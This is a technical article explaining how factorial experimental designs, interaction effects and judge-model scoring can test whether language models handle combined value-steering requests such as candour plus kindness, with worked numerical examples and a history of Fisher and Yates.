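# Factorial designs for testing combinations of value settings in language models

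## Value steering and factorial experiments

A factorial experiment varies two or more things in combination to test whether the effect of one depends on the state of another. Agricultural researchers developed the modern method in the 1920s and 1930s, mostly in work on fertilisers. The method also suits tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users can ask these models to express particular values in their answers, such as candour, kindness or respect for tradition. People often want several values at once, and a model that follows each request on its own may still fail when the requests are combined.

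Value steering means changing which values a model's responses express. A value setting is the requested level of one value, such as high or low candour.

### Three ways to steer a model

The easiest way to steer a model's values is through the prompt. A user can ask for the change, and an operator (a business that builds a product on a model) can write instructions into the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far prompts could steer six open models. They added statements of principle to the system prompt, for instance that thorough work is important, and then asked the model whether it would say various other statements. Adding more principles generally moved the answers further in the intended direction, but models were often easier to steer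 one way than the other. Many were easier to steer against utilitarianism than towards it, and on some traits some models did not move in the positive direction at all.

A developer can train the model further on examples or ratings that favour the wanted values, which changes the model's numerical weights. The prompt then needs no instructions about those values, but training requires computing power and access to the weights, and most users have neither.

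The remaining way is to change the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text, while the model runs. Researchers can find directions in the activations that are associated with particular traits. Adding such a direction, called a steering vector, strengthens or weakens the trait. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) applies a version of this to pairs of competing values in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. At layer 12, the method replaces each activation *h* with *h* + (α − *u*ᵀ*h*)*u*, where *u* is a direction of length one. This sets the component of *h* along *u* to the chosen dose α and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. Positive doses pushed the answers towards the value given priority in a written constitution, negative doses pushed them the other way, and stronger doses made the text less coherent.

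A factorial experiment can use any of these methods. All it needs is settings that the experimenter can switch independently.

### Why anyone wants combinations

Developers commonly train models on feedback pooled from many people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that this aligns a model with average preferences and obscures legitimate differences, though it grants that other ways of pooling feedback could preserve disagreement. One response is what *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls steerable pluralism, in which a model takes on a particular perspective when someone asks for it. The paper distinguishes this from presenting the whole range of reasonable views and from matching the spread of views in a population.

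Several kinds of clients ask for value steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions adapting a model to a culture and personalising it to one user's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) adds organisations, which may want different policies applied to their decisions. These clients will almost always differ from one another on more than one value. A hospice and a software firm might both want candour but very different amounts of kindness.

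*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) says that a benchmark for steerable models should allow arbitrary trade-offs between values. Models have trouble with such trade-offs, and as recently as October, *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) described combining several steered attributes effectively as a continuing challenge. Some tests cannot detect this problem. For example, each statement in the data that Miehling and colleagues used is labeled for a single trait, so their benchmark measures how far each trait moves by itself and, as they acknowledge, cannot be used to study traits steered jointly.

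### A two-by-two example

Suppose a developer steers a model on candour (A) and kindness (B), each either low or high, and scores the candour of the responses from 0 to 10. The average scores, invented for illustration, are these:

| | Kindness low | Kindness high |
|---|---|---|
| **Candour low** | 2 | 2 |
| **Candour high** | 8 | 4 |

A factor is anything the experimenter varies. The two factors here are the candour setting and the kindness setting. The states a factor can take are its levels, which here are low and high. A cell is a combination of one level from each factor, so the table has four cells.

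Suppose the developer tests one setting at a time, starting with both low. Raising candour takes the score from 2 to 8. The developer then returns candour to low and raises kindness, and the score stays at 2, so kindness appears to have no effect on candour. The additive prediction for both settings high is the starting score plus the two separate effects, or 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The model actually scores 4, which the developer could not have predicted from the three cells tested.

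In the four cells, raising candour adds 6 points to the candour score when kindness is low but only 2 when kindness is high. The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the others, here (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, which is not the effect at either level of kindness. The interaction is the extent to which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. It is measured as a difference of differences, here 2 − 6 = −4. Calculating it from the effects of kindness gives the same answer, since raising kindness changes the candour score by 0 when candour is low and by −4 when candour is high. Some statisticians halve the figure by convention. The effect of the kindness setting on the candour score is an example of spillover, and in this model it appears only when candour is also set high.

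Measuring interactions against the sum of the separate effects is a choice. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, cautioned that the additive law is "provisionally imposed by the statistician" and is not implicit in the data. A model can also fail without any interaction. If the scores were 4 with both settings low, 8 with candour alone, 0 with kindness alone and 4 with both high, the interaction would be zero, because kindness would lower the candour score by 4 points at either level of the candour setting. The model would still score a middling 4 for someone who asked for high candour. Testing one setting at a time would expose this failure, but not the one in the table.

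### The average claim and the universal claim

The evidence needed to show that a model can hold arbitrary combinations of value settings depends on which of two claims is being tested. The average claim is that interactions are small overall, so that scores across many values and prompts are close to their additive predictions, while the universal claim is that no combination fails.

Definitions of steerability tend to require a model to express all the requested values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) call a model steerable if its response to a query expresses every requested value at about the requested intensity, so a response that gets four values right and misses a fifth does not meet the definition.

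Steering can be accurate on average and still miss badly in one combination of values. Ten values with two levels each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. If 1,023 of them hit their targets exactly and one misses by 6 points, the average miss is about 0.006 points, which a summary would round to zero. That average may be the right measure for a developer choosing between two steering methods, but it doesn't help an operator whose product always runs in the one bad cell.

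The effect of each setting alone is a poor guide to where such a cell might be. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, give the example of gene pairs that can compensate for each other, so that disrupting both can do much more than the sum of disrupting each. They also point out that testing every combination soon becomes infeasible. Twenty two-level settings already make more than a million cells. Although one failure is enough to refute the universal claim, confirming it therefore requires either exhaustive testing or an assumption about the untested cells.

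### From barley fields to a quarrel about interactions

Researchers crossed treatments before statisticians developed the theory of factorial experiments. Yates contrasts two nineteenth-century trials at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. In the Broadbalk wheat experiment, the evidence on each mineral salt came mostly from a single pair of plots. In the Hoosfield barley experiment of 1852, minerals were applied in strips along the field and nitrogen in strips across it, which produced all the combinations. Almost the whole field contributed to each comparison, and the experimenters could see how each fertiliser performed with and without the others.

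Ronald Fisher, Rothamsted's first statistician, made this a principle. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) called the standard advice to investigate one question at a time "wholly mistaken" and argued that large, complex experiments were more efficient than simple ones. His colleague Frank Yates developed much of the working method. One of Yates's examples, a trial on peas, has the same structure as the candour table. Total yields from six plots per treatment were 317.3 pounds with no fertiliser, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it, a difference of −28.2. Yates observed that, if those figures were right, someone who tested nitrogen only on plots already treated with potash would have dismissed its effect as trivial.

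That difference was not statistically significant, and Jerzy Neyman attacked this weakness when Yates presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in 1935. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) trace the exchange in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Neyman held that experimenters want to know the effect of one treatment at a given level of the other. He called a factorial trial "rather a poor experiment" because it has little power to detect such effects. He thought interactions were even harder to find, calling them "practically undetectable". He constructed a case in which a real interaction failed to reach significance while the main effects were quite different from the effects in the separate cells. He concluded that the method worked very well where there were no interactions but "may give unsatisfactory results"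 where they existed.

Yates replied that the objection was self-defeating, since only factorial experiments can assess interactions. He added that researchers should expect to establish an interaction over a series of experiments rather than in a single trial. Two years later, in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, Yates (1937) compared researchers to ostriches when they vary one factor and guess at the rest.

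After the meeting, Yates also halved his definition of an interaction, which halved its standard error. Senn (2022), in *The rule of three*, thinks this was not quite fair as a response to Neyman. He is surely right, because the effect shrinks by the same factor as the error and so is no easier to detect. Neyman was correct that interactions take a lot of data to detect, though, as Yates said, only a factorial experiment can measure them. A small factorial experiment on a language model that finds no significant interaction is therefore weak evidence for the average claim, and weaker still for the universal one.

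Medical researchers later took up factorial designs for a different reason. In 1978 the epidemiologist Richard Peto recommended them as a way to answer two questions with one trial, and it became a British tradition to use them only where researchers expected no interaction. The ISIS-2 trial, which gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks aspirin, a clot-dissolving drug, both or neither, relied on that assumption, and the benefits did appear to be additive. Effects are not always additive. Walwyn and colleagues rework a trial of text messages for smokers into a two-by-two table. Among smokers who received neither of two kinds of message, 41% reported that they had stopped smoking. With either kind alone the figure was 43%, so addition predicts 45% for both together, but the actual figure was 31%.

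*Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) extends Neyman's work to two-level factorial designs. Each unit has one potential outcome for every cell, and an effect is a comparison among those outcomes. For a plot of peas or a smoker, we can observe only one of these outcomes. A language model can answer the same prompt in all four cells of a two-by-two design, as many times as the budget allows, so Neyman's complaint about precision has less force here than in agricultural experiments.

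## Defining the settings and scoring the responses

Running the same prompt in every cell gives a fair comparison only if the value settings are the sole difference between cells. That depends on how the experimenter defines the levels, words the instructions and arranges them in the prompt. Scoring matters just as much, because a careless scoring method can produce interactions that are not present in the model's answers.

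### Levels and the neutral condition

The simplest factor has two levels, on and off. For candour, the prompt either contains an instruction to be candid or doesn't. If the levels are low and high instead, the prompt contains an instruction at both levels. But "low candour" could mean that the model should give candour little weight or that it should be evasive, and a model may be able to do one but not the other.

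Graded levels remove some of the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues asked models to answer as someone who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). In activation steering, the grade is the number that multiplies the steering vector. Extra levels add many more cells, with five values making 1,024 cells at four levels but only 32 at two. But two levels can't show where a model stops responding. Models moved readily towards hedonism but were hard to move away from it, and they hardly moved in either direction on conformity. On security they mostly moved down, because they already endorsed it strongly before any steering.

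The unsteered model is therefore a poor stand-in for a neutral one. Miehling and colleagues also found that many models started well away from the midpoint of a trait. A high starting point can make two settings appear to interact when they don't. Suppose a model scores 6 out of 10 for candour by default, and two different settings each add 3 points. The additive prediction for both together is 12, but the scale stops at 10, so the measured interaction will be −2 or lower however well the model follows instructions. It is worth testing the default as its own cell and choosing levels that leave room at both ends of the scale.

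An "off" cell has a shorter prompt than an "on" cell, and almost any added instruction may change an answer somewhat. Adding a dummy instruction of similar length to the "off" cell, such as one about date formats, helps separate the effect of the value from the effect of adding any instruction.

### Wording and position

Each setting is given to the model as specific words at a specific place in its input. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, found that the strength of prompt steering varied by a factor of two across natural phrasings of the same request. When Kim and colleagues replaced their descriptions of an attitude with sample texts that expressed it, the largest shifts became smaller. An experiment with one wording per level therefore measures the effect of the wording along with the effect of the value. For example,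 if the candour instruction is vivid and the kindness instruction is bland, candour will seem to override kindness.

The usual remedy is to write several wordings for each level and draw one at random for each run, independently of the other settings. The order of the instructions also needs to vary, because if the candour instruction always comes first, any advantage of coming first counts as an effect of candour. Randomising the order averages that advantage out. Making order a factor doubles the number of cells, but it lets the experimenter measure the advantage and see whether the interaction depends on order. (Two instructions have an order only when both are present, so this works better with low and high levels than with on and off.) An operator who will use only one system prompt can test it as written, though the result then applies only to that prompt.

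Alternating the wordings in a fixed sequence can make them line up with a pattern in the test items. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much rewording affects models that grade other models, describes making this mistake. It rotated pairs of prompt templates through items that alternated between correct and incorrect answers. The two cycles ran in step, so the template pair revealed whether the answer was correct, yet the data passed every check in place at the time. A grader that always gave the same verdict would have appeared to strongly prefer some templates.

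### Levels can be crossed, priorities cannot

High candour and high kindness are absolute settings, each on its own scale. An experimenter can cross them freely because asking for one doesn't rule out asking for the other. The experiment tests whether the model can deliver both.

Relative priorities do not allow a full factorial design, because the setting of one value limits the settings of the others. Pan and colleagues describe a client's wishes with lists of weights such as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). If the weights must sum to one, a client who gives candour 0.7 has only 0.3 left for everything else. With only two values, the weight on candour determines the weight on kindness, so no cell can have both high or both low, and the interaction cannot be calculated without those cells. Rankings have the same limitation. Three values can be ranked in only six orders, none of which puts two values first,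 whereas setting each value independently at one of three levels would give 27 cells.

This constraint can also arise in experiments that use levels. When Kim and colleagues steered five values together, they used five arrangements of a single list, (2, 1, 1, −1, −2), so exactly one value had the top setting each time. Such a test can show which request wins, but not what happens when a client wants all five values strongly.

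Statisticians handle weights with mixture designs, which they developed for recipes and industrial blends. The experimenter tests each ingredient alone and then several blends, and fits a curve. For two values with weights *w*_A and *w*_B, the usual model is

Y = β_A *w*_A + β_B *w*_B + β_AB *w*_A *w*_B

Here β_A and β_B are the scores when one value has all the weight, and β_AB measures how far the blends depart from a straight line between them. If the candour score is 8 with all the weight on candour, 2 with all of it on kindness and 4 with an even split, the straight line predicts 5 for the even split, and β_AB is −4. β_AB resembles a factorial interaction but has a different meaning. Kindness can gain weight only if candour loses the same amount, so nobody can tell which of the two changes lowered the score.

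When the settings are rankings, each order is a treatment. The experimenter can test every order or choose a set in which each value holds each rank equally often, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. The results show how a value's score changes as it moves from third place to first.

A client may want to set both the level of each value and the priority between them, for instance high candour and high kindness, with candour taking precedence when they conflict. The priority rule can then be a third factor with two levels, "candour first" and "kindness first", crossed with the other two.

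### Control, spillover and interaction

The candour and kindness example so far had only candour scores. Adding invented kindness scores gives this table:

| Candour setting (A) | Kindness setting (B) | Candour score (Y_A) | Kindness score (Y_B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2 | 3 |
| High | Low | 8 | 1 |
| Low | High | 2 | 8 |
| High | High | 4 | 6 |

The effect of A on Y_A is control, the effect the developer wanted, and it averages 4 points. The effect of A on Y_B is spillover. Raising candour lowers the kindness score by 2 points, whichever way kindness is set. The interaction A×B is −4 on Y_A, as before, and zero on Y_B. Someone who scored only candour would miss the drop in kindness.

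A developer who knows that high candour always lowers kindness by 2 points can compensate by asking for a little more kindness. An interaction is harder to correct for because the right adjustment depends on the other settings, so someone has to test the combination to find it.

Ten values have 10 control effects and 90 possible spillovers. There are also 45 pairs of settings, each of which could interact on any of the ten scores. Intuitions about people are a weak guide to which values steering will affect, so scoring only those that seem related to the steered value could miss spillovers. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested whether correlations between human traits predict how training a model on one trait changes its others. The rank correlation between predicted and observed spillover was about 0.32. The average rank correlation between the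 three models in the study was 0.69, so the models shared much of a pattern that the human correlations didn't predict.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured spillover on a large scale. They steered three small open models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five kinds of activation steering, and tested each steered model on 18 datasets. These covered the steered behaviour and also others such as sycophancy, morality and reasoning. If *y* is a dataset's score between 0 and 1 before steering and *y*′ the score afterwards, the two measures are:

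- Effectiveness = the mean of (*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*) over the datasets for the steered behaviour
- Entanglement = the square root of the mean of (*y*′ − *y*)² over all the other datasets

Dividing by 1 − *y* adjusts for the starting point, since a model at 0.9 has less room to improve than one at 0.5. Squaring prevents a gain on one dataset from cancelling a loss on another, although it also counts an improvement as heavily as damage. Reasoning hardly changed under any steering. Scores for social behaviours such as sycophancy fell most, by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination also moved political views, which few people would have thought to check, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Siu and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time, so their results measure spillover but not interactions.

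Pan and colleagues instead had a judge model compare each steered answer with an unsteered answer to the same question and decide which emphasized a particular value more. The target effect is how often the steered answer won on the steered value, and spillover is its average win rate on the other values. The net steering effect is the target effect minus spillover. The steering vectors for different values pointed in similar directions, so adding one also pushed the activations along the others. Correcting for this overlap raised the net effect in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points on questions about climate change.

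Most of that improvement came from the unsteered values. The target effect rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while the effect on the other values fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Since 50% means no change, the corrected steering was making the model emphasize the other values less. This raises the net steering effect, but a user who wanted more emphasis on accuracy and no change elsewhere would consider it an error. Averaging can also hide a fall in one unsteered value behind a rise in another, so it is safer to report each value's score separately.

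### Distance from the target

When a request specifies every value, the experimenter can also measure how far the response lands from the whole target. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for rewriting tasks. They scored texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that a text is a point in a four-dimensional space. Let *s* be the original text, *t* the target and *r* the model's rewrite. Then:

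- Steering error = ‖*t* − *r*‖, the straight-line distance from the rewrite to the target
- Miscalibration = the part of *t* − *r* that lies along the requested direction *t* − *s*, divided by ‖*t* − *s*‖
- Orthogonality = the part of *t* − *r* at right angles to that direction, divided by ‖*r* − *s*‖

All three are zero for a perfect rewrite. Suppose a text starts at 0.2 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.6 with formality unchanged. The model produces 0.5 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), about 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the model made only three quarters of the requested change in difficulty. Orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42, about 0.71, because the model raised formality as much as difficulty.

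The main test had 2,048 requests, each asking for changes on three of the four dimensions. The prompts said "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. Chang and colleagues sorted targets and results into matching bands before scoring, so that models would not be penalized for the vagueness of these words. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but not much better at avoiding other changes. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one. The best median any model achieved was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

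Reading difficulty and formality gave the clearest example. When users asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text and said nothing about formality, it also made the text more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when users asked for both to change in the same direction and 0.535 when they asked for opposite changes, such as harder but less formal text. The scoring rules don't force this link, because difficulty depends on the lengths of words and sentences, while formality depends on the mix of parts of speech.

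Spillover alone could produce this gap, without any interaction. Suppose that asking for harder text always adds 0.1 to formality, and that asking for more or less formality always moves it by 0.2 when the user wanted 0.3. A request for harder and more formal text then hits its formality target exactly, but a request for harder and less formal text lowers formality by only 0.1 and misses by 0.2. The results differ even though the effects simply add up. To fix the failure, a developer needs to know whether it comes from spillover or interaction, which requires the scores from the separate cells.

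In a version with only difficulty and formality, Chang and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B's mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.119 with further training. Orthogonality, where lower is better, didn't improve, going from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model had an unfair advantage on this measure because it copied the source text in 13% of cases, and a model that changes nothing has no side effects. This is a good reason to always report spillover and control together.

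They also report that training cut the gap in orthogonality between requests that moved the two attributes together and requests that opposed them from 0.114 to 0.005, and they take this as a sign of more independent control. But the gap narrowed mainly because the easier requests, which moved both attributes together, worsened from 0.216 to 0.322, perhaps partly because the model had stopped copying. Opposed requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

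### Choosing how a judge scores

Chang and colleagues picked attributes that a formula can score, because errors in scoring could otherwise be mistaken for errors in steering. No formula can score a value such as kindness, so most experiments on values ask another language model, called a judge, to score the responses. The form of the question given to the judge makes a large difference to the scores.

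The obvious form is a direct rating, such as a number from −10 to 10 for how strongly a text supports a value. Kim and colleagues compared this with a ranking method on 10,000 texts per value. In their ranking method, the judge sees the response among five anchor texts, whose scores already span the scale, and puts all six in order from most supportive to most opposed. It does this three times with different anchors. A statistical model then finds the score that best explains where the response landed, assuming that a text with score θ comes first in a group with probability proportional to e^θ. The comparison came out clearly in favour of ranking:

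| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| How often judges disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed the value | 48% | 29% |
| Mean variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean change when the judge's prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts was more supportive | 77.4% | 84.2% |

A disagreement rate of 29% about whether a text is for or against something is still high. The scores are also comparable only within one value, so a 5 for candour is not equivalent to a 5 for kindness. This doesn't affect interactions, which compare scores for one value across cells, but it makes it hard to tell whether a spillover is larger than the control effect that caused it.

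Pan and colleagues compared pairs of answers for a similar reason. They had found that absolute scores barely changed with subtle shifts in emphasis. When they repeated the judging with a model from another company, the averages for each steering method hardly changed, but the two judges agreed only moderately on individual pairs (Cohen's κ = 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An average over hundreds of answers may therefore be reliable even if individual verdicts are not, so this kind of scoring supports the average claim better than the universal one.

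Some of this disagreement is noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges each question 50 times and found that the verdict flipped 14% of the time on average. A majority vote over 11 trials would cut the expected number of wrong verdicts in a 100-question test from about 14 to 5. But repetition can't remove a consistent bias. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales while keeping the meaning of each point, and this affected every judge to some degree, even after allowing for noise. One remedy is to randomise the direction of the scale on each call and convert the scores back, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did.

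Judges also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models mark the same student essays, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000. Switching to a newer version of a judge moved the scores by up to 133 points. A constant bias cancels when the experimenter subtracts one cell's score from another's, if the same version scores every cell. If the provider updates the judge halfway through, while the experimenter is scoring the cells in order, the update will look like an effect of the settings.

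Scale compression is harder to correct. On two of four sets of English essays, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. If a judge scores steered responses this way, the cell with both settings high will score too low, which will look like a negative interaction between the settings. The pattern was reversed on one of the other sets, so a standard correction would not be safe.

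Missing scores can cause similar problems. *JudgeSense* found that one judge declined to score a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none. A judge that tends to decline harsh answers would leave scores missing mainly in the cells with high candour and low kindness. Experimenters should count refusals in each cell rather than drop them without reporting them.

### When one impression affects every score

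Psychologists have known for a century that a rater's overall impression of someone affects the ratings of particular qualities. They call this the halo effect. In a steering experiment, the halo effect could create spillover or interaction that exists only in the judge's scores.

Suppose a judge's kindness score is three parts true kindness and one part candour, because frank answers make a good impression. The kindness scores in the four cells of the table above then change from 3, 1, 8 and 6 to 2.75, 2.75, 6.5 and 5.5. The true spillover from candour to kindness was −2, but it appears to be only −0.5. The true interaction on kindness was zero, but it appears to be −1, because the kindness score now includes a quarter of the interaction on candour. Halo can therefore hide real spillover as well as create false spillover. A halo that only mixes the scores in fixed proportions can't create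 an interaction if none of the values has one, although a halo that starts above some threshold of quality could.

There is good evidence that judges' scores for different qualities are correlated. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o and found that scores for correctness, completeness and style depended largely on a single underlying factor. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. These correlations don't prove halo, since correct answers may also be more complete. Sunkavalli tested for halo more directly, by removing the differences that essay quality and judge severity could explain and measuring the correlation that remained. For the six cheaper judges, the median remaining correlation was 0.31 when a single call scored all the qualities and 0.16 when each quality was scored in a separate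 call.

Those judges were marking essays, and the size of the effect on steered responses is unknown. I still expect some false spillover in any experiment that collects all its scores in one call. Separate calls cost more, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses them as its main method for this reason. Separate calls only halved the effect in Sunkavalli's test, so experimenters need other checks too.

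Experimenters can check the judge by editing responses by hand. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged and change it when a small edit alters that quality. To look for false spillover, an experimenter can make an answer kinder without changing its frank content and see whether the candour score changes. If it does, the error comes from the judge, because the steered model had no part in the edit.

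Another check compares several ways of scoring the same traits. Two measures of kindness should agree with each other more than either agrees with a measure of candour. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 such tests on personality traits. Different measures of the same trait nearly always agreed to some extent, but only 68% of the tests met all the criteria for telling traits apart. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which are closely related, often failed. Spillover between two similar values is therefore more suspect than spillover between unrelated ones.

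The most common way to check a judge is to compare its scores with human ratings. For *PERSONA* (2026), a study of steering personality traits, three experts rated 200 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the judge's. A second judge from another company did about equally well. This agreement is reassuring about control of each trait, but a judge can track each trait closely even if one trait influences its score for another. People also show this halo effect. When Sunkavalli compared judges with two trained human raters on the same essays, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible human. A human check for false spillover works better if each rater scores only one value and doesn't know which settings produced the response.

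## Full factorial designs and how an interaction is calculated

A full factorial design tests every cell, or combination of factor levels. With *k* factors at two levels each, it has 2ᵏ cells, so each extra factor doubles the number to test. Testing them all lets the experimenter see whether the interaction between two settings depends on a third. If it does, the interaction between those two settings can be positive, negative or zero, depending on how the experimenter codes the data.

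### The sign table

Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a third setting, respect for tradition (C), and scores candour from 0 to 100. The table gives invented average scores for the eight cells and marks low settings with a minus and high settings with a plus.

| Candour (A) | Kindness (B) | Tradition (C) | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Candour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 32 |
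| + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 82 |
| − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 32 |
| + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 62 |
| − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 22 |
| + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 84 |
| − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 34 |
| + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 52 |

Statisticians call this a sign table. Each interaction column is the product of the signs of the factors in its name, so the AB column has a plus where candour and kindness are at the same level and a minus where they differ. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* applies this rule to any number of factors.

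Each column yields one number. To find it, attach the column's signs to the scores, add them up and divide by eight. For AB the sum is 32 − 82 − 32 + 62 + 22 − 84 − 34 + 52 = −64, which gives −8. The results for all the columns are the coefficients of a regression in which each *x* is −1 for a low setting and +1 for a high one:

Score = 50 + 20*x*_A − 5*x*_B − 2*x*_C − 8*x*_A*x*_B + 0*x*_A*x*_C + 0*x*_B*x*_C − 3*x*_A*x*_B*x*_C

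The 50 is the average of all eight scores. Eight cells determine eight coefficients, so the equation reproduces every score exactly. For instance, with all three settings high, it gives 50 + 20 − 5 − 2 − 8 − 3 = 52.

Every coefficient is calculated from all eight scores. Any two columns agree in four rows and disagree in the other four, so one effect doesn't distort the estimate of another, and dropping the three-way term from the regression leaves the other coefficients unchanged. An experimenter who ran only four of the eight cells could not estimate all the effects separately.

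### Three numbers with the same name

Researchers use the word "interaction" for three different numbers. For candour and kindness they are:

- the coefficient, −8, which is how far the interaction moves a cell from where the main effects would put it
- the conventional factorial effect, −16, which is the average of the four cells with a plus in the AB column (42) minus the average of the four with a minus (58)
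- the difference of differences, −32. Averaged over the two levels of tradition, raising candour adds 56 points when kindness is low and 24 when kindness is high.

The factorial effect is twice the coefficient, and the difference of differences is four times the coefficient, so two papers could report interactions of −8 and −32 for the same data. Main effects can also be reported on different scales. The coefficient for candour is 20, but raising candour from low to high adds 40 points on average. The safest way to judge whether an interaction is large compared with a main effect is to compare their coefficients.

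For the three-way interaction, the multipliers are two and eight. The difference of differences for candour and kindness is −20 when tradition is low and −44 when it is high. This is a change of −24, which is eight times the coefficient of −3.

A design with ten factors has 10 main effects, 45 two-way interactions, 120 three-way interactions and 848 interactions among four or more factors. Most analysts look only at the main effects and perhaps the two-way interactions. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023), an early factorial study of language models, also examined three-way interactions. It tested 1,536 combinations of model and prompt design on the same 600 questions. One factor, calibration, corrects for a model's bias towards particular answers. On average, it reduced accuracy for all but the smallest model. But it had eight significant interactions with other factors,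 and the smallest models reached their highest accuracy when calibration was combined with particular instructions and examples. The number of examples in the prompt had few or no interactions, so its small average benefit was a good estimate of its effect in any given setup.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Much statistical software codes a factor's levels as 0 and 1 by default rather than −1 and +1, which changes what the coefficients mean. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021) shows that in a two-by-two experiment, the 0/1 coefficient for a factor is its effect when the other factor is at its baseline level, coded 0. With −1/+1 coding, twice the coefficient is the effect averaged equally over both levels of the other factor. The interaction coefficients differ only by a factor of four.

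With three factors, the two-way interactions differ too. Here are the coefficients for the candour scores under three codings. In the last column, the baseline is the all-high cell, so each term describes lowering a setting.

| Term | −1/+1 | 0/1 from all low | 0/1 from all high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50 | 32 | 52 |
| A | 20 | 50 | −18 |
| B | −5 | 0 | 32 |
| C | −2 | −10 | 10 |
| AB | −8 | −20 | −44 |
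| AC | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| BC | 0 | 12 | −12 |
| ABC | −3 | −24 | 24 |

The interaction between candour and tradition can correctly be reported as 12 when kindness is low, −12 when kindness is high, or 0 when averaged over both. When kindness is low, raising candour adds 50 points with tradition low and 62 with tradition high. When kindness is high, it adds 30 points with tradition low and 18 with tradition high. Someone who read only the 0/1 regression from the all-low cell might conclude that candour and tradition reinforce each other, which is true only for clients who want little kindness.

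A baseline is useful when it corresponds to something real, such as an operator's product that already runs with every setting off. Coding the settings 0/1 from that cell then shows what each addition will do. When the levels are low and high, neither is a natural starting point, and −1/+1 coding is usually better. Zhao and Ding also describe a way to weight the levels unequally. If 20% of clients want high kindness, the analyst can subtract 0.2 from the 0/1 variable for kindness before computing any interaction terms. In a two-by-two regression on the scores averaged over tradition, the coefficient for candour is then 0.8 × 56 + 0.2 × 24 = 49.6, its average effect for that group of clients.

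### Comparing combinations without a baseline

In *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, Egami and Imai (2019) proposed the average marginal interaction effect (AMIE), a measure for finding which combinations do unusually well or badly. They developed it for conjoint analysis, a kind of survey in which people judge profiles with randomly varied attributes. Many of those attributes, such as religion or occupation, have no natural baseline.

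Let Y(*a*, *b*) be the average score with factor A at level *a* and factor B at level *b*, and let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be the baseline levels. What Egami and Imai call the conventional interaction effect is the difference of differences, without any halving:

ξ(*a*, *b*) = Y(*a*, *b*) − Y(*a*₀, *b*) − Y(*a*, *b*₀) + Y(*a*₀, *b*₀)

This subtracts the effect of each factor with the other at its baseline. The AMIE subtracts the effect of each factor averaged over the levels of the other:

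π(*a*, *b*) = [Y(*a*, *b*) − Y(*a*₀, *b*₀)] − [Ȳ_A(*a*) − Ȳ_A(*a*₀)] − [Ȳ_B(*b*) − Ȳ_B(*b*₀)]

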